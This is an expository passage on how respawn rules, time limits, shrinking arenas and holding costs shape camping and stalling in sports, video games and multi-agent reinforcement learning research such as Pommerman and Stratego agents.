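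Leibo and colleagues also matched policies from the most peaceful and most aggressive settings against each other in every setting. Where the results posed a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both do better if neither is aggressive than if both are. Respawning contributes to this because two aggressive agents typically take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

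Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience were less aggressive. The researchers think the extra experience helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim.

### Waiting for the flag

In Capture the Flag, a used resource returns to a place everyone knows. A player scores by carrying the enemy flag home and touching it to their own team's flag, which must be at its base. The captured flag then reappears in the enemy base. A dropped flag also returns to its own base as soon as one of its owners touches it. In the earlier example's terms, there is one site, and a player already waiting there doesn't have to cross the map.

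Jaderberg and colleagues found that their agents learned this tactic early in a training run of about 450,000 games. To identify it, they divided play into two-second clips and had a program sort the clips into 32 groups of similar behaviour. One group showed agents camping in the opponents' base.

Only agents that worked on both a fast and a slow timescale camped in this way. Waiting for a flag means passing up immediate activity for a later reward, so a longer memory of events may help, although the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

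The agents' rewards are another clue. Each agent could adjust how much it valued 13 events in the game, and training favoured adjustments that won matches. Early on, agents highly valued picking up the enemy flag, which a camper is well placed to do. They later reduced this value and doubled both their reward for tagging opponents and their penalty for an enemy capture. Towards the end of training, as this penalty grew, agents again commonly defended their home base.

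*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the research, describes another temporary behaviour. Midway through training, agents followed their teammates around, but they largely stopped as they learned to divide the work between them.

The rules for returning players also favour defence. A tagged player goes back to its own base after a delay, and each team's flag is in or near the place where its players return. A defender tagged beside its flag therefore returns close to it, while an opponent camping in the same room has to cross the map again after being tagged. The opponent is away from the flag for longer, even though the official delay is the same for both.

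The flag's return rule never changed during the experiment, so the results can't show how much camping the rule caused. Comparing it with a rule that returns the flag to one of several places would test that. The n-site calculation suggests that camping would decline, but so would guarding at home, because defenders wouldn't know where their own flag would be.

### Camping on returning players

In many shooting games, the players themselves are the resource, because each elimination scores a point and the victim soon reappears. Waiting where opponents return is called spawn camping. As with apples, if players return at one of ten places at random, a camper at one of those places meets only a tenth of them on average.

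A 2016 contest for programs playing the shooter Doom used two common safeguards. According to *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018), players returned immediately at the point furthest from everyone else and were invulnerable for the first two seconds. Returning at the furthest point gives a player some distance, but it can also make their location predictable. In a two-player game, the survivor can work out which point is furthest from their own position.

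Some programs still waited for opponents, often circling the same spot on the contest's larger maps until a target appeared. The organisers attributed this to generally weak strategy, including poor navigation and exploration, so the waiting may reflect the programs' limited abilities more than the incentives in the rules.

Programs also lost almost nothing by dying, because they returned instantly. F1 won on the smaller map with 559 points despite dying 413 times, while the runner-up, Arnold, scored 413 and died 217 times. The organisers added a ten-second wait in 2017. Each program had played for 110 minutes in 2016. If they had died at the same rate while in play, a ten-second wait would have kept F1 out for about 38% of the contest and Arnold for about 25%.

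A longer wait to respawn therefore encourages players to stay alive, which can mean fighting better or hiding. In a contest over a resource, it also increases what an attacker gains, as in Gathering. Lengthening the wait to discourage reckless attacks may therefore lead to more ambushes.

#### A team that learned to camp

In King of the Hill, a Melting Pot game, the reward can lead a team to spawn camp. Two teams of four shoot at each other and paint the ground, and a team controls the hill in the centre when its colour covers at least 80% of it. Each member normally earns 1 for every step the team controls the hill. Leibo and colleagues trained one group this way, and it spent most of its time near the hill.

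The researchers trained other groups with a different reward, given to an agent only when it eliminated an opponent while its own team controlled the hill. One of these groups learned to wait where its opponents respawned. Paint stays in place when players leave, so the team could keep control of the hill without standing on it. The tactic still worked when the researchers scored the team by the normal rules.

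Agapiou and colleagues also used an extra reward to produce spawn-camping players for the 2022 version of the game, though they needed no such reward to get ordinary self-play started. Together with the first group's behaviour, this suggests that holding the hill did not by itself give agents much reason to camp.

The designers recommend running straight past the campers and starting to take the hill. The campers must then give up their position and return in disorder to defend the hill. This works because the hill is a second prize that the campers can't protect from where they are. It would fail if they could block every route out, and the designers advise an agent playing alongside the campers to help them do so.

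#### Protecting returning players

Video game designers can protect players who have just respawned by making them briefly invulnerable, placing automated guns around their base, or respawning them near a teammate instead of at a fixed point.

Brief invulnerability helps only if it lasts long enough for a player to get out of the camper's reach. If leaving the area takes four seconds and protection lasts two, the camper can wait two seconds and then shoot. In a version of this that players call spawn trapping, attackers wait just outside the protected area or until the protection runs out. Longer protection can let the respawned player attack without risk, unless firing ends it.

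Respawning near a teammate makes it harder to predict where a player will appear, since teammates move. But it can put the player back into a fight, and it gives a team with one well-hidden member a steady supply of reinforcements. Guns around a base protect it better, but they also make it safer to stay inside.

### Rare monsters and private copies

Online role-playing games have had this problem with resources for decades. In EverQuest, valuable items came from monsters that reappeared in known places, and several groups would compete for them in the same dungeon, sometimes harassing one another. Groups also found that they gained experience fastest by staying in one spot while one member lured monsters back. Some players and critics nicknamed the game "EverCamp".

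Shooter games have a similar problem with strong weapons and vehicles that respawn a fixed time after someone takes them. A player waiting for a tank is not helping the rest of the team. When two teammates wait for the same tank, the one who doesn't get it sometimes kills the other or destroys the tank. Destroying it is resource denial, since neither player can then use it.

Moving the prize around would discourage waiting at any one site. In a game with thousands of players, though, each site may still attract a crowd unless the number of sites grows with the number of players. Many designers have instead given each group its own copy of the dungeon, called an instance. Guild Wars, for example, creates a separate copy of its combat areas for each group that enters.

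When each group can enter its own fresh copy of an area, called an instance, it has no other groups to exclude and much less reason to camp for a rare monster. But members of one group may still compete over what they find, and the journey to the entrance may still be dangerous if other players can attack them on the way.

Private copies of a dungeon, called instances, can make its rewards less rare, which moving a resource or shortening a removal time does not. If fifty groups compete for one sword a day, giving each group its own dungeon can raise the supply to fifty swords a day. Brad McQuaid, the lead designer of EverQuest, argued in 2005 that instances could damage a game's economy and its community. Raph Koster, another designer, replied that instances should appear only where a separate pocket of space makes sense within the game's fictional world.

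## What do time limits do, and who gains when time runs out?

A time limit only restricts how long an agent can profit from holding a resource or putting off a fight, whereas respawning changes where a resource or a removed player returns. Whether a limit discourages stalling depends mostly on what each side gets when time runs out.

A match clock limits the length of the whole contest. A possession limit limits how long one side may hold the resource before it must act or give it up. A no-progress limit ends or changes the game after a set number of moves without a decisive event, such as a capture.

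| Limit | Example | Usual result when time runs out | Who gains by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match clock | 48 minutes of professional basketball | The side that is ahead wins | The leader |
| Possession limit | 24 seconds to take a shot | The holder loses the ball | The side without the ball |
| No-progress limit | 50 chess moves each without a capture or pawn move | A draw | The side that would otherwise lose |

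Changing what happens when time runs out can change who stalls. For most of baseball's history, if darkness or a curfew stopped a game before about five innings had been played, the teams replayed it from the beginning. A losing team could therefore avoid a loss by wasting time. In July 1954 the St. Louis Cardinals tried this against the Philadelphia Phillies and had to forfeit, so stalling was no better for them than losing.

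### What a match clock does to a lead

In the waiting game described earlier, two tied sides both wait unless a draw is bad enough for them, and a match clock doesn't change that. But suppose one side is ahead and will win if nothing happens before time runs out. Waiting is then worth −1 to the trailing side. An attack that succeeds three times in ten is worth −0.4, so the trailing side attacks, as it would with any chance of success above zero.

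The time limit ends the deadlock, but the leader still has no reason to attack. It can expect 0.4 by defending. If the leader can run away or keep the ball out of reach, the trailing side never gets to attack, and the lead is worth the full 1.

Near the end of a contest, the leader can gain more by using up time than it loses by giving up points. In a 2008 Australian rules football match, Richmond led by six points when one of its players twice took the ball over his own team's scoring line. Each time, he gave the opponents a point but used up time, and Richmond won by four. From 2009, the league banned defenders from doing this deliberately unless they were under pressure from an opponent.

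A leading team may instead give up points to save time, as happened in American football's Super Bowl XLVI. The New England Patriots led 17–15 with 64 seconds left, but the New York Giants were close enough to run down the clock and then kick for the lead. The Patriots let them score a touchdown immediately to get the ball back with 57 seconds to play. The Patriots then failed to score and lost 21–17.

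### How basketball stopped teams from holding the ball

In the early years of the National Basketball Association (NBA), a team with the lead could pass the ball around until the game ended. Its opponents could try to steal the ball, or foul a player and hope he missed the free throws. In November 1950 the Fort Wayne Pistons beat the Minneapolis Lakers 19–18. A game in January 1951 went to six overtime periods, with only one shot attempted in each. The teams stalled even though the score was tied, because holding the ball for the last shot left the opponents no time to reply.

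The NBA introduced a shot clock for the 1954–55 season, at the suggestion of Syracuse Nationals owner Danny Biasone. He reckoned that an entertaining game had about 120 shots, and dividing 48 minutes (2,880 seconds) by 120 gives 24 seconds per shot. A team that neither scores nor hits the rim in that time loses the ball. Average scoring rose 17%, from 79.5 points per team per game in the season before the change to 93.1 in the season after it. The league also limited team fouls in 1954–55, so the shot clock may not account for the whole increase.

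Suppose the leading team has the ball with 240 seconds left. Without a possession limit it could hold the ball until the end. With a 24-second limit there are ten possessions left, and the trailing team gets five of them even if both sides use all their time. In general, if the leader holds the ball for *h* seconds at a time and its rival for *s*, the rival gets about

*T* / (*h* + *s*)

possessions in the remaining *T* seconds. A trailing team that shoots after eight seconds would get seven. (This ignores fouls and assumes that a team never recovers its own missed shot.)

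Even with a 24-second shot clock, a basketball team that is ahead can use up 24 seconds at a time, and once fewer than 24 seconds remain in the game, the shot clock no longer forces it to shoot. Trailing teams therefore foul on purpose near the end, which stops the game clock and gives them a chance to get the ball back after the free throws. The Elam Ending, a proposed rule, turns off the game clock late in the game and has the teams play to a target score. The leader then can't win by waiting, and a team that fouls risks giving its opponents points they need to reach the target.

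To prevent stalling, a possession limit has to be short compared with the time left. In American football, a team has four plays to gain ten yards and up to 40 seconds between plays. If it leads with 120 seconds left and its opponents have no time-outs, it can run out the clock by kneeling with the ball three times, without using its fourth play. Canadian football allows three plays, with 20 seconds between them, and stops the clock after each play in the last three minutes, so a leading team can use up only a little over 40 seconds.

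#### The four corners offense

American college basketball had no national shot clock for another three decades. Its best-known stalling tactic was the four corners offense, in which four players stood in the corners of the attacking half while the fifth dribbled in the middle. Defenders had to spread out to try for a steal, which often gave the team with the ball an easy route to the basket. John McLendon created the tactic by the early 1950s, and Dean Smith made it famous at the University of North Carolina.

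Leading teams stalled to protect their leads, but some weaker teams stalled throughout a game to reduce the number of possessions. Suppose the stronger team wins 55% of exchanges, and whoever wins more exchanges wins the game. The weaker team then wins about 16% of games with 101 exchanges, but 37% of games with 11. A shot clock prevents teams from shortening the game this way, so it also reduces an underdog's chance of winning.

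College rule-makers tried remedies other than a shot clock through the 1970s. Some people in the college game thought the NBA's clock left too little time to work for a good shot and would make teams play more alike. Opinion shifted after the 1982 Atlantic Coast Conference final, in which North Carolina protected a small lead by keeping the ball for about seven minutes at the end of the game and beat Virginia 47–45. The conference tried a shot clock the next season, and colleges adopted one nationally in 1985.

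### Football's eight-second rule

A football goalkeeper holding the ball is in a stronger position than a basketball team in possession, because opponents aren't allowed to challenge for it. For years the laws gave goalkeepers six seconds to release the ball. If they took longer, the other team got an indirect free kick, from which a goal counts only if a second player touches the ball. Some goalkeepers held the ball for more than 20 seconds anyway.

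Referees rarely enforced the rule. *Goalkeeper holding the ball for too long*, published by IFAB, which writes football's laws, gives two main reasons. The punishment, an indirect free kick, is hard to manage so close to goal, especially when the defenders have to line up between the goalposts. Some people also thought it too harsh, since it gave opponents a good chance of scoring when they had not had the ball.

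Since July 2025, goalkeepers have had eight seconds to release the ball before the other team is awarded a corner kick. According to IFAB's *Goalkeepers controlling the ball with their hand(s)/arm(s)* (2025), goalkeepers release the ball within four seconds when they want to start a quick attack, take five to eight when they can't find a teammate or another player is in their way, and are deliberately wasting time if they hold it longer. Most goalkeepers who are trying to play on can therefore release the ball within the new, longer limit.

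The referee starts the count once satisfied that the goalkeeper has clear control, even if the goalkeeper is lying on the ground. Otherwise a goalkeeper could delay the count by falling over unnecessarily and staying down. The referee raises a hand and counts down the last five seconds as a warning, but this also lets the goalkeeper see exactly how much time is safe to waste.

#### Does a milder penalty work better?

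A player deciding whether to break a rule has to consider both the penalty and the chance of receiving it. Suppose a team concedes an average of 0.2 goals from a free kick near its goal and 0.04 from a corner. If referees award a free kick for one in 200 of the times a goalkeeper holds the ball too long, the team concedes an average of 0.001 goals per long hold. If they instead award a corner for nine in ten, the average is 0.036. With these figures, the corner is the better deterrent as long as referees award it more than five times as often as they would the free kick.

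IFAB reports that in trials in Malta, no goalkeeper held the ball for more than eight seconds in 179 matches. In 240 trial matches in England and Italy, it happened five times, always towards the end of a match. Of the coaches, goalkeepers and referees surveyed, 72.5% said the game was faster.

Goalkeepers obeyed the new rule in the trials, but there were so few offences that the results give little evidence of how consistently referees would punish them. The trials changed the limit, the penalty and the countdown together, and their organisers wanted systematic enforcement. Strict enforcement of the old penalty alone might have had a similar effect, though the original problem was that referees were reluctant to use it. The trials also excluded the top two levels of domestic football, where a referee's decision can matter more.

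The Premier League first enforced the rule in August 2025. Pulse Sports' *Premier League enforces new ‘eight-second rule’ for goalkeepers* (2025) reports that Tottenham received a corner after Burnley's Martin Dúbravka held the ball for 14 seconds. It was only the third minute of the match, so the referee was willing to apply the rule even when a team had little to gain by wasting time, but one decision doesn't show how often other referees did the same.

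Play in general became slower that season. Caley (2026) reports in *New rule changes in soccer are speeding up play* that the ball was in play for only 55% of the time in Premier League matches, the lowest share in years. Throw-ins, free kicks, goal kicks and corners all took longer. A limit on one kind of delay leaves players free to use others, but restarts may have slowed for a different reason, since teams were also taking time over throw-ins to set up attacks.

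The Premier League extended its countdown rule to throw-ins and goal kicks in 2026–27. *Premier League confirms rule changes for 2026-27* (Shaw, 2026) describes a five-second count when a team clearly delays either restart. If the count runs out, the opponents get the throw-in, or a corner instead of the goal kick. A player being substituted has ten seconds to leave the field; otherwise, the substitute must wait at least a minute to come on. According to Caley, by October 2026 the ball was in play for longer, even though matches were slightly shorter. But the season was only about two months old, and several rules had changed at once.

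### No-progress limits in chess and Stratego

In chess, a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 75 such moves each, the game ends automatically. Players can't keep making captures and pawn moves forever, because captured pieces never return and pawns never move backwards. If any threat also reset the count, a player could keep resetting it by moving a piece back and forth.

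The 50-move limit in chess helps a player who would otherwise lose. With two bishops against a lone knight, for example, the stronger side can need up to 66 moves to force a win, so a defender who holds out for 50 gets a draw. The international chess federation once allowed extra moves in certain endings, but later returned to 50 for all of them.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules that directly restrict repeated threats in competitive Stratego. Under the two-square rule, a piece may not cross the boundary between the same two squares on more than three of its owner's turns in a row. The continuous-chasing rule covers longer chases and generally bars the chasing player from making a threat that would repeat an earlier position in the chase. One of the main Stratego websites also declares a draw after 200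 moves without a battle. Every battle removes at least one of the 80 pieces, so a game under this limit must end within 16,000 moves.

#### Making DeepNash more eager

DeepNash, the Stratego agent described earlier that repeatedly threatened weaker pieces, played games that ended in a draw after 2,000 total moves or 200 moves without an attack. A threat that the opponent kept avoiding did not count as an attack, so DeepNash could keep threatening pieces for a long time while the game moved closer to a draw.

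*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes two changes to DeepNash. DeepNash could still make three back-and-forth threats, as the two-square rule allows. After that, it could make only one threat at a time with the same piece against the same target in the same small area. If the target retreated, DeepNash could not immediately threaten it again unless it had no other move. The restriction did not apply to its opponents.

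The second change made DeepNash act as if it had less time. The network receives a number *r*, the fraction of the 200 moves already used up since the last attack. During play, the developers replaced it with

*r*′ = 1 − (1 − *r*)².

After 80 quiet moves, *r* is 0.4 and *r*′ is 0.64. DeepNash therefore behaves as if 72 moves remain before a draw, when 120 actually remain. *r*′ still reaches 1 only when the game is drawn. The developers made both changes to reduce the same behaviour, so DeepNash's results don't show how much each one helped.

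Long games also gave DeepNash's opponents a reason to stall. Its policy assigned small probabilities to obvious blunders, so an opponent could avoid attacks and make harmless moves until DeepNash made one. If the chance of a serious mistake were 0.1% per turn, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over 100 turns and about 63% over 1,000. The developers reduced this incentive by removing moves with a probability below 3%.

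#### A shorter limit in training

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger Stratego agent, Ataraxos, which beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. The match games allowed 200 moves without a battle, but Ataraxos trained with a limit of 100. Sokota and colleagues found that training with the shorter limit worked better, perhaps because it discouraged dawdling and produced better games to learn from.

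Ataraxos also receives the count as a fraction of the limit. After 80 quiet moves in a match, this input is 0.4, which in training meant that 60 moves were left. The shorter limit has an effect similar to DeepNash's altered clock, although Ataraxos was trained with the shorter limit from the start.

Ataraxos still stalls when stalling helps it. In the opening, it accepts draws more readily than people do if trying to make progress would have negative expected value, which is the same condition that makes players wait in the waiting game. When behind, it stalls and pesters its opponent to slow them down, which some players consider rude. A shorter limit can discourage pointless delay and still leave the losing side a reason to seek a draw.

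### What learning agents need to know about time

An agent can't learn to use a time limit well if it doesn't know how much time is left. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-state game. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can wait for no reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. Every later step in the trap gives a reward of −1. If the game lasts ten steps, the agent should wait for nine and jump on the tenth. An agent that can't tell the first step from the tenth does best never to jump, because jumping on the first step would give it a total of −8.

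Another of their games shows how the right amount of risk can depend on the time left. A car is nine places from an exit, behind a slow queue. At each step, staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the game. With unlimited time, a car that stays in the queue is certain to reach the exit, while one that always overtakes reaches it only 35% of the time. With nine steps left, staying in the queue succeeds 0.2% of the time and overtaking 13%. Agents that could see the remaining time learned to take more risk when time was short, as a trailing team does near the end of a match.

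Hiding the clock can make an agent passive. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on a simulated task where a one-legged robot earns rewards for moving forward and for staying upright. An agent that could not see the clock and did not discount future rewards learned to stay in place and collect the reward for staying upright. An agent that could see the clock learned to leap forward just before time ran out.

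Showing agents the match clock lets them respond correctly to the rules, including rules that reward stalling. For example, an agent that is ahead can learn to protect its lead until the end.

#### When the game hasn't really ended

Researchers often stop a training game after a fixed number of steps just to start again from a different situation. The game could have continued, so the learning algorithm should not treat this cut-off as a true ending.

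The algorithm moves its estimate for an action towards *r* + γ · max *Q*, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. At a true ending nothing comes next, so only *r* remains. At an artificial cut-off, the algorithm should keep the second term, which estimates what the agent would have earned if the game had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. With this method, the simulated robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, although its training games lasted only 200.

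The mistake could hide resource denial. At the apple tree, the guard loses one apple by shooting but more than recovers it while the rival sits out for 25 steps. If the researchers restart the game every ten steps, the guard can gain at most one extra apple before the restart. If the algorithm treats the restart as a true ending, the guard would learn that shooting never leaves it better off. The researchers might then wrongly conclude that the rules of the longer game don't encourage resource denial.

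How unfinished games are scored matters in self-play too. If a game that reaches its maximum length counts as a draw, the losing side can gain by delaying. If the algorithm instead treats the limit as an artificial cut-off, the losing side keeps its estimated value of, say, −0.9, and gains nothing by delaying. This works only if the estimate is accurate. It is also the wrong choice if the real competition scores unfinished games as draws, because the agent then needs to learn that rule.

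Reinforcement learning software now commonly distinguishes a true ending from a cut-off because time ran out. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a widely used interface between learning programs and their environments, which signals the first as termination and the second as truncation. If a race terminates after a set number of laps, the agent should plan for exactly that many, but if the race is truncated, the agent should drive as if it will continue.

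*Jaxnasium* (2026) describes a newer set of tools that does the same. Its environments restart automatically, so the first observation after a cut-off belongs to the next game. The software therefore saves the old game's last observation, which the algorithm needs to estimate what would have come next. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the difference between termination and truncation the most consequential implementation detail in the field.

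Another remedy is to let training games run past their usual limit, as in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). If an agent can earn at most *R* per step, the rewards lost by stopping *m* steps after the usual limit are worth no more than

*R*γ^*m* / (1 − γ)

at that limit. With *R* at 1 and γ at 0.99, keeping the loss below 1 takes 459 extra steps. This avoids relying on the algorithm's own estimate but makes every training game longer.

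### Leases on shared resources in computer systems

Computer systems use time limits to stop one program from blocking a resource that others need. Before changing a shared file, a program may ask a server for a lock, which gives it exclusive access. Without a time limit, if the program crashes before releasing the lock, the others could wait forever, even though nobody is trying to keep them out.

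A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. Suppose a program holds a 30-second lease on a file and renews it every ten seconds. If the program crashes, the lease has between 20 and 30 seconds left, so other programs wait about 25 seconds on average. A shorter lease would free the file sooner but require more frequent renewals, and a brief network fault would be more likely to make a working program lose its lock.

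A program can also cause trouble if it doesn't detect that its lease has expired. It might freeze for a minute, then resume writing to a file that the server has since given to another program. To prevent this, the server can give each new lease a higher number, and the file system can reject any change that carries a lower number than one it has already received. If the frozen program held lease 7 and the new holder has used lease 8, the file system rejects the frozen program's changes.

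A working program can still renew its lease forever. An ordinary lease resets whenever the holder asks, unlike basketball's shot clock, which resets only when the ball hits the rim or changes hands. To prevent hoarding as well as abandoned locks, a designer could limit renewals or refuse them when another program is waiting. With a 30-second lease and at most three renewals, no program could keep the file for more than two minutes at a time, but a job that needed two and a half minutes would lose its lock before it finished.

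## Can a shrinking arena or a rising cost of holding force a contest?

A time limit can end a standoff without either side having fought. Designers who want the players to fight can also take away the safe ground where players wait, usually by closing in the edges of the arena, or increase the penalty for each further step of waiting or holding.

In the waiting game described earlier, taking away the safe ground produces a winner but gives the players no reason to fight sooner. Suppose closing walls push two equally skilled sides together if neither has attacked. Each then wins half the time, so waiting is worth 0, the same as a draw. A lone attack before the walls close is still worth −0.4, so both sides wait for the walls.

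A weaker side has a reason to attack before the shrinking arena forces a fight. If it would win only 30% of fights at close quarters, waiting for the walls to close in has an expected value of −0.4, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. It does better to attack early whenever the attack has more than a 30% chance of success. The stronger side can wait, much as a leader can under a match clock.

Closing walls may also help programs that stopped attacking before they learned how, because the walls force them to practice at close quarters. If this practice raises the success rate of their attacks above one half, waiting is no longer their best policy.

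A holding cost lowers the value of waiting directly. Say each agent pays *c* per step until someone attacks, *m* steps remain, and the rival never attacks. Attacking now is better than waiting until the end when

*c* × *m* > *a*,

where *a* is the defender's edge, 0.4 in this example. In an 800-step game, a cost of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.8, so attacking is worthwhile at the start. By step 400 only 0.4 remains to be paid, and an agent that hasn't attacked by then does better to sit out the rest. If the cost instead rises steadily from zero and adds up to the same 0.8, attacking stays worthwhile until about step 566. (In the war of attrition, too, a higher cost shortens contests, though the players lose as much overall.)

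### Why Pommerman agents stop placing bombs

Pommerman, a research version of the video game Bomberman, has a long record of standoffs and attempts to end them. Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Pommerman* as a test for programs that have to cooperate and compete. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board with permanent and wooden walls. At each step, an agent can stay put, move one square or place a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later and destroys any agent or wooden wall within range along its row and column. In the team version, agents in opposite corners are partners, and a team wins by eliminating both opponents. If each team still has a survivor after 800 steps, the game is a tie.

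Wooden walls separate the agents at first, which protects an agent that never places a bomb. A bomb opens a way out, but beginners often fail to escape the blast. Resnick and colleagues describe a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, in which an agent avoids blowing itself up by never placing a bomb.

Suppose a beginner that uses bombs kills itself in 50% of games, kills its opponent in 10% and draws the rest. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the beginner averages −0.4, the same as a lone attacker in the waiting game. The opponent averages 0.4 by staying in its corner.

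*Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019) calls rewards of this kind deceptive. After a win, the learning algorithm makes the winner's actions more likely, even if the opponent blew itself up and the winner did nothing to cause it. RBC Borealis, the research institute behind the Skynet team, warns that such wins can reward camping. Team play can also reward camping, because both partners receive the reward for winning even if one eliminates both opponents while the other camps.

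Agents can learn to win without placing bombs. SimpleAgent, a rule-based program that comes with Pommerman, places bombs near its opponents and then moves away. When two agents try to enter the same square, both stay where they were. Agents that RBC Borealis trained against SimpleAgent learned to block its escape by repeatedly moving towards the square it was trying to enter, until its own bomb killed it. They stopped placing bombs, which made them easy targets for other opponents.

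Ties are common even among programs that do attack. According to Pommerman's *Getting Started* guide, when four SimpleAgents play with no teams, each wins about 18% of games and about 28% end in ties.

### Skynet's draws

Gao and colleagues built Skynet for the Pommerman team competition of December 2018. To keep it from constantly killing itself, they added a filter that blocked moves into flames, moves to squares where a bomb would trap it, and some dangerous bomb placements. They also trained it against opponents that never placed bombs, so it couldn't win through an opponent's mistake.

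This removed the false wins but left many draws. Skynet won about 70% of its training games against opponents that stood still. Against opponents that moved at random while avoiding explosions, its win rate never reached 20%, and nearly all the other games were draws. A draw earned a final reward of zero, which Gao and colleagues think partly explains why Skynet learned slowly.

The same researchers entered a second team, a version of SimpleAgent that placed a bomb only when certain of a kill, and it came seventh out of 25. This mediocre program became hard to beat mainly because it used fewer bombs. In tests, Skynet beat ordinary SimpleAgents about 70% of the time but beat the cautious version only about 10% of the time.

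In *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios*, Osogami and Takahashi (2019) ran many more matches between the top five teams from the competition and counted ties as results. Each team also played 500 matches against itself. The three highest-placed teams used tree search, which chooses a move by looking ahead through possible continuations, while the other two used policies learned in training.

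| Program | Place in 2018 | Method | Ties in 500 matches against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hakozaki | 1st | Tree search | 388 |
| Eisenach | 2nd | Tree search | 162 |
| Dypm | 3rd | Tree search | 393 |
| Navocado | 4th | Learning | 405 |
| Skynet | 5th | Learning | 443 |

Skynet tied 89% of these matches. Equal strength accounts for some of the ties, since Skynet tied only 148 of 1,000 matches against the stronger Hakozaki and lost 845. But Eisenach also played an equal opponent and tied far less often, perhaps because its developers had added tactics to reduce ties. Even with those tactics, Eisenach won only 139 matches against Hakozaki and lost 490.

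Dypm's results show that extra caution can add to the ties. When Dypm looks ahead, it assumes for a set number of steps that its rivals could be in several places at once. Osogami and Takahashi tested different settings against a version of Dypm without this assumption. Raising the number of steps from three to four cut Dypm's losses from 5.1% to 4.2% but increased its ties from 17.1% to 22.7%, so it won less often.

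#### Fewer draws on the same board

Some Pommerman agents draw because they can't find or corner an opponent. In *Pow-Wow*, Yoneda, Walter and Naradowsky (2020) trained two versions of a team against SimpleAgents. In one version, partners automatically shared their own positions and the position of a target enemy. The team without this information tied 38 of its 50 test games, won eight and lost four. The team with it tied 22, won 21 and lost seven.

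Rewards can also get agents past the stage where bombs mostly kill their owners. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, combined a reward *e* for exploring with the game's own reward *R*:

*r* = α*e* + (1 − α)*R*, where α = 1 − tanh(1.2*x*).

Here *x* is the average number of enemies that die per game, from 0 to 2. While no enemies die, α, the weight on the exploration reward, is 1, so an agent earns rewards for opening up the board and is not penalized for blowing itself up. The weight falls to 17% at one death per game and to under 2% at two. If the agent does worse against a harder opponent, the weight goes back up. Huynh and colleagues also tried reducing the weight on a fixed schedule, but that agent got stuck on the second of three types of training opponent.

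Their finished agent's reported win rate against Skynet was 96.23%, which probably leaves out ties. If each pair of teams played 100 matches, as the paper suggests, the only way to get 96.23% is to win 51 of 53, which would mean the other 47 were ties. The agent was clearly better than Skynet in games that had a winner, but it won only 30% against Dypm and about 5% against Hakozaki.

### Collapsing walls

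For the 2018 competition, Resnick and colleagues announced that they would replay a tied game once on the normal board. If the replay was also a tie, they would replay it with collapsing walls until someone won. In this version, the passages along the border turn into permanent wall at a set time, and any agent standing there dies.

Later accounts disagree about whether the competition used collapsing walls. Gao and colleagues write that it did, while Yoneda and colleagues write that Pommerman competitions did not. Osogami and Takahashi, whose program won, report that the organisers introduced the walls only after a second tie, as planned, which could explain the disagreement.

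Shrinking the arena only after two ties keeps a tournament from getting stuck, but it hardly changes the incentives in the first two games. A team that fights well in a small space could even play for two ties to reach the game where the walls close in.

Skynet trained only on boards where the walls did not move. Its filter checked for flames and bombs, so it would not have kept Skynet off a border square that was about to close. In the competition, Skynet and Navocado tied five of their eight games, while Navocado won two and Skynet one. Gao and colleagues give no separate results for games with collapsing walls, so it isn't clear whether the unfamiliar rule hurt Skynet's performance.

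An agent could learn to leave the border in time if it trained with the walls and could observe the step count. But an agent trained only with walls may learn to wait for them to bring its opponents closer, and then do nothing on a board that never shrinks.

#### Walls from the start

Yoneda and colleagues used collapsing walls in every game when they recruited people to play against Hakozaki. Some preliminary games had lasted more than 300 steps, which took over two hours because the players could discuss each move. With collapsing walls, permanent blocks began to fill the outer edge of the board at step 100. No match then lasted more than 200 steps, and a typical one took about 15 minutes.

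The walls may not account for the whole effect. The researchers also arranged the permanent blocks in a regular pattern, because random placement had made explosions easier to avoid, and made the outermost squares solid from the start. They also ended a match as soon as either human player died.

The human teams won 15 of these 80 matches, lost 48 and tied 17. A tie meant that all the agents died together, or that the match ended when one of the two programs was already dead. Closing walls can cause the first kind of tie by killing the last survivors on the same step.

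Softmax's *Pommerman*, an online league running in 2026, closes the board well before the original game's 800-step limit. The outer rings turn to wall at ticks 96 and 120 and crush anyone standing there. Each program gives one order every four ticks, so it has 24 orders before the first closing and six more before the second. If each closing removes one ring, the board shrinks from 121 squares to 81 and then to 49. If no more rings close, two careful teams could still avoid each other in the middle.

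### The last safe ground

Battle royale games, in which many players fight until one is left, use the same idea with a circular safe area. The circle shrinks during the match, and players outside it lose health. This brings survivors together, so no one has to search a large map for the last opponent.

In Softmax's *Battle Royale*, 2 to 16 programs have one life each, and a circle shrinks over 150 seconds to 3% of the arena's area, or about 17% of its original width. A player outside the circle loses one of its 20 health points every 48 ticks. Stepping briefly back inside doesn't reset the count, so a player can't avoid damage by repeatedly crossing the line.

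The circle can also move camping to a new place. If it always closes on the centre, players know from the start where the last safe ground will be, and whoever gets there first can wait for the others. Softmax puts the most powerful guns in the centre, which gives players another reason to go there early. Points for survival time also make hiding worthwhile for a player that doesn't expect to win. The league's baseline programs don't rely on the circle alone to bring about the last fights, because an extra rule makes them approach the nearest enemy once three or fewer players remain.

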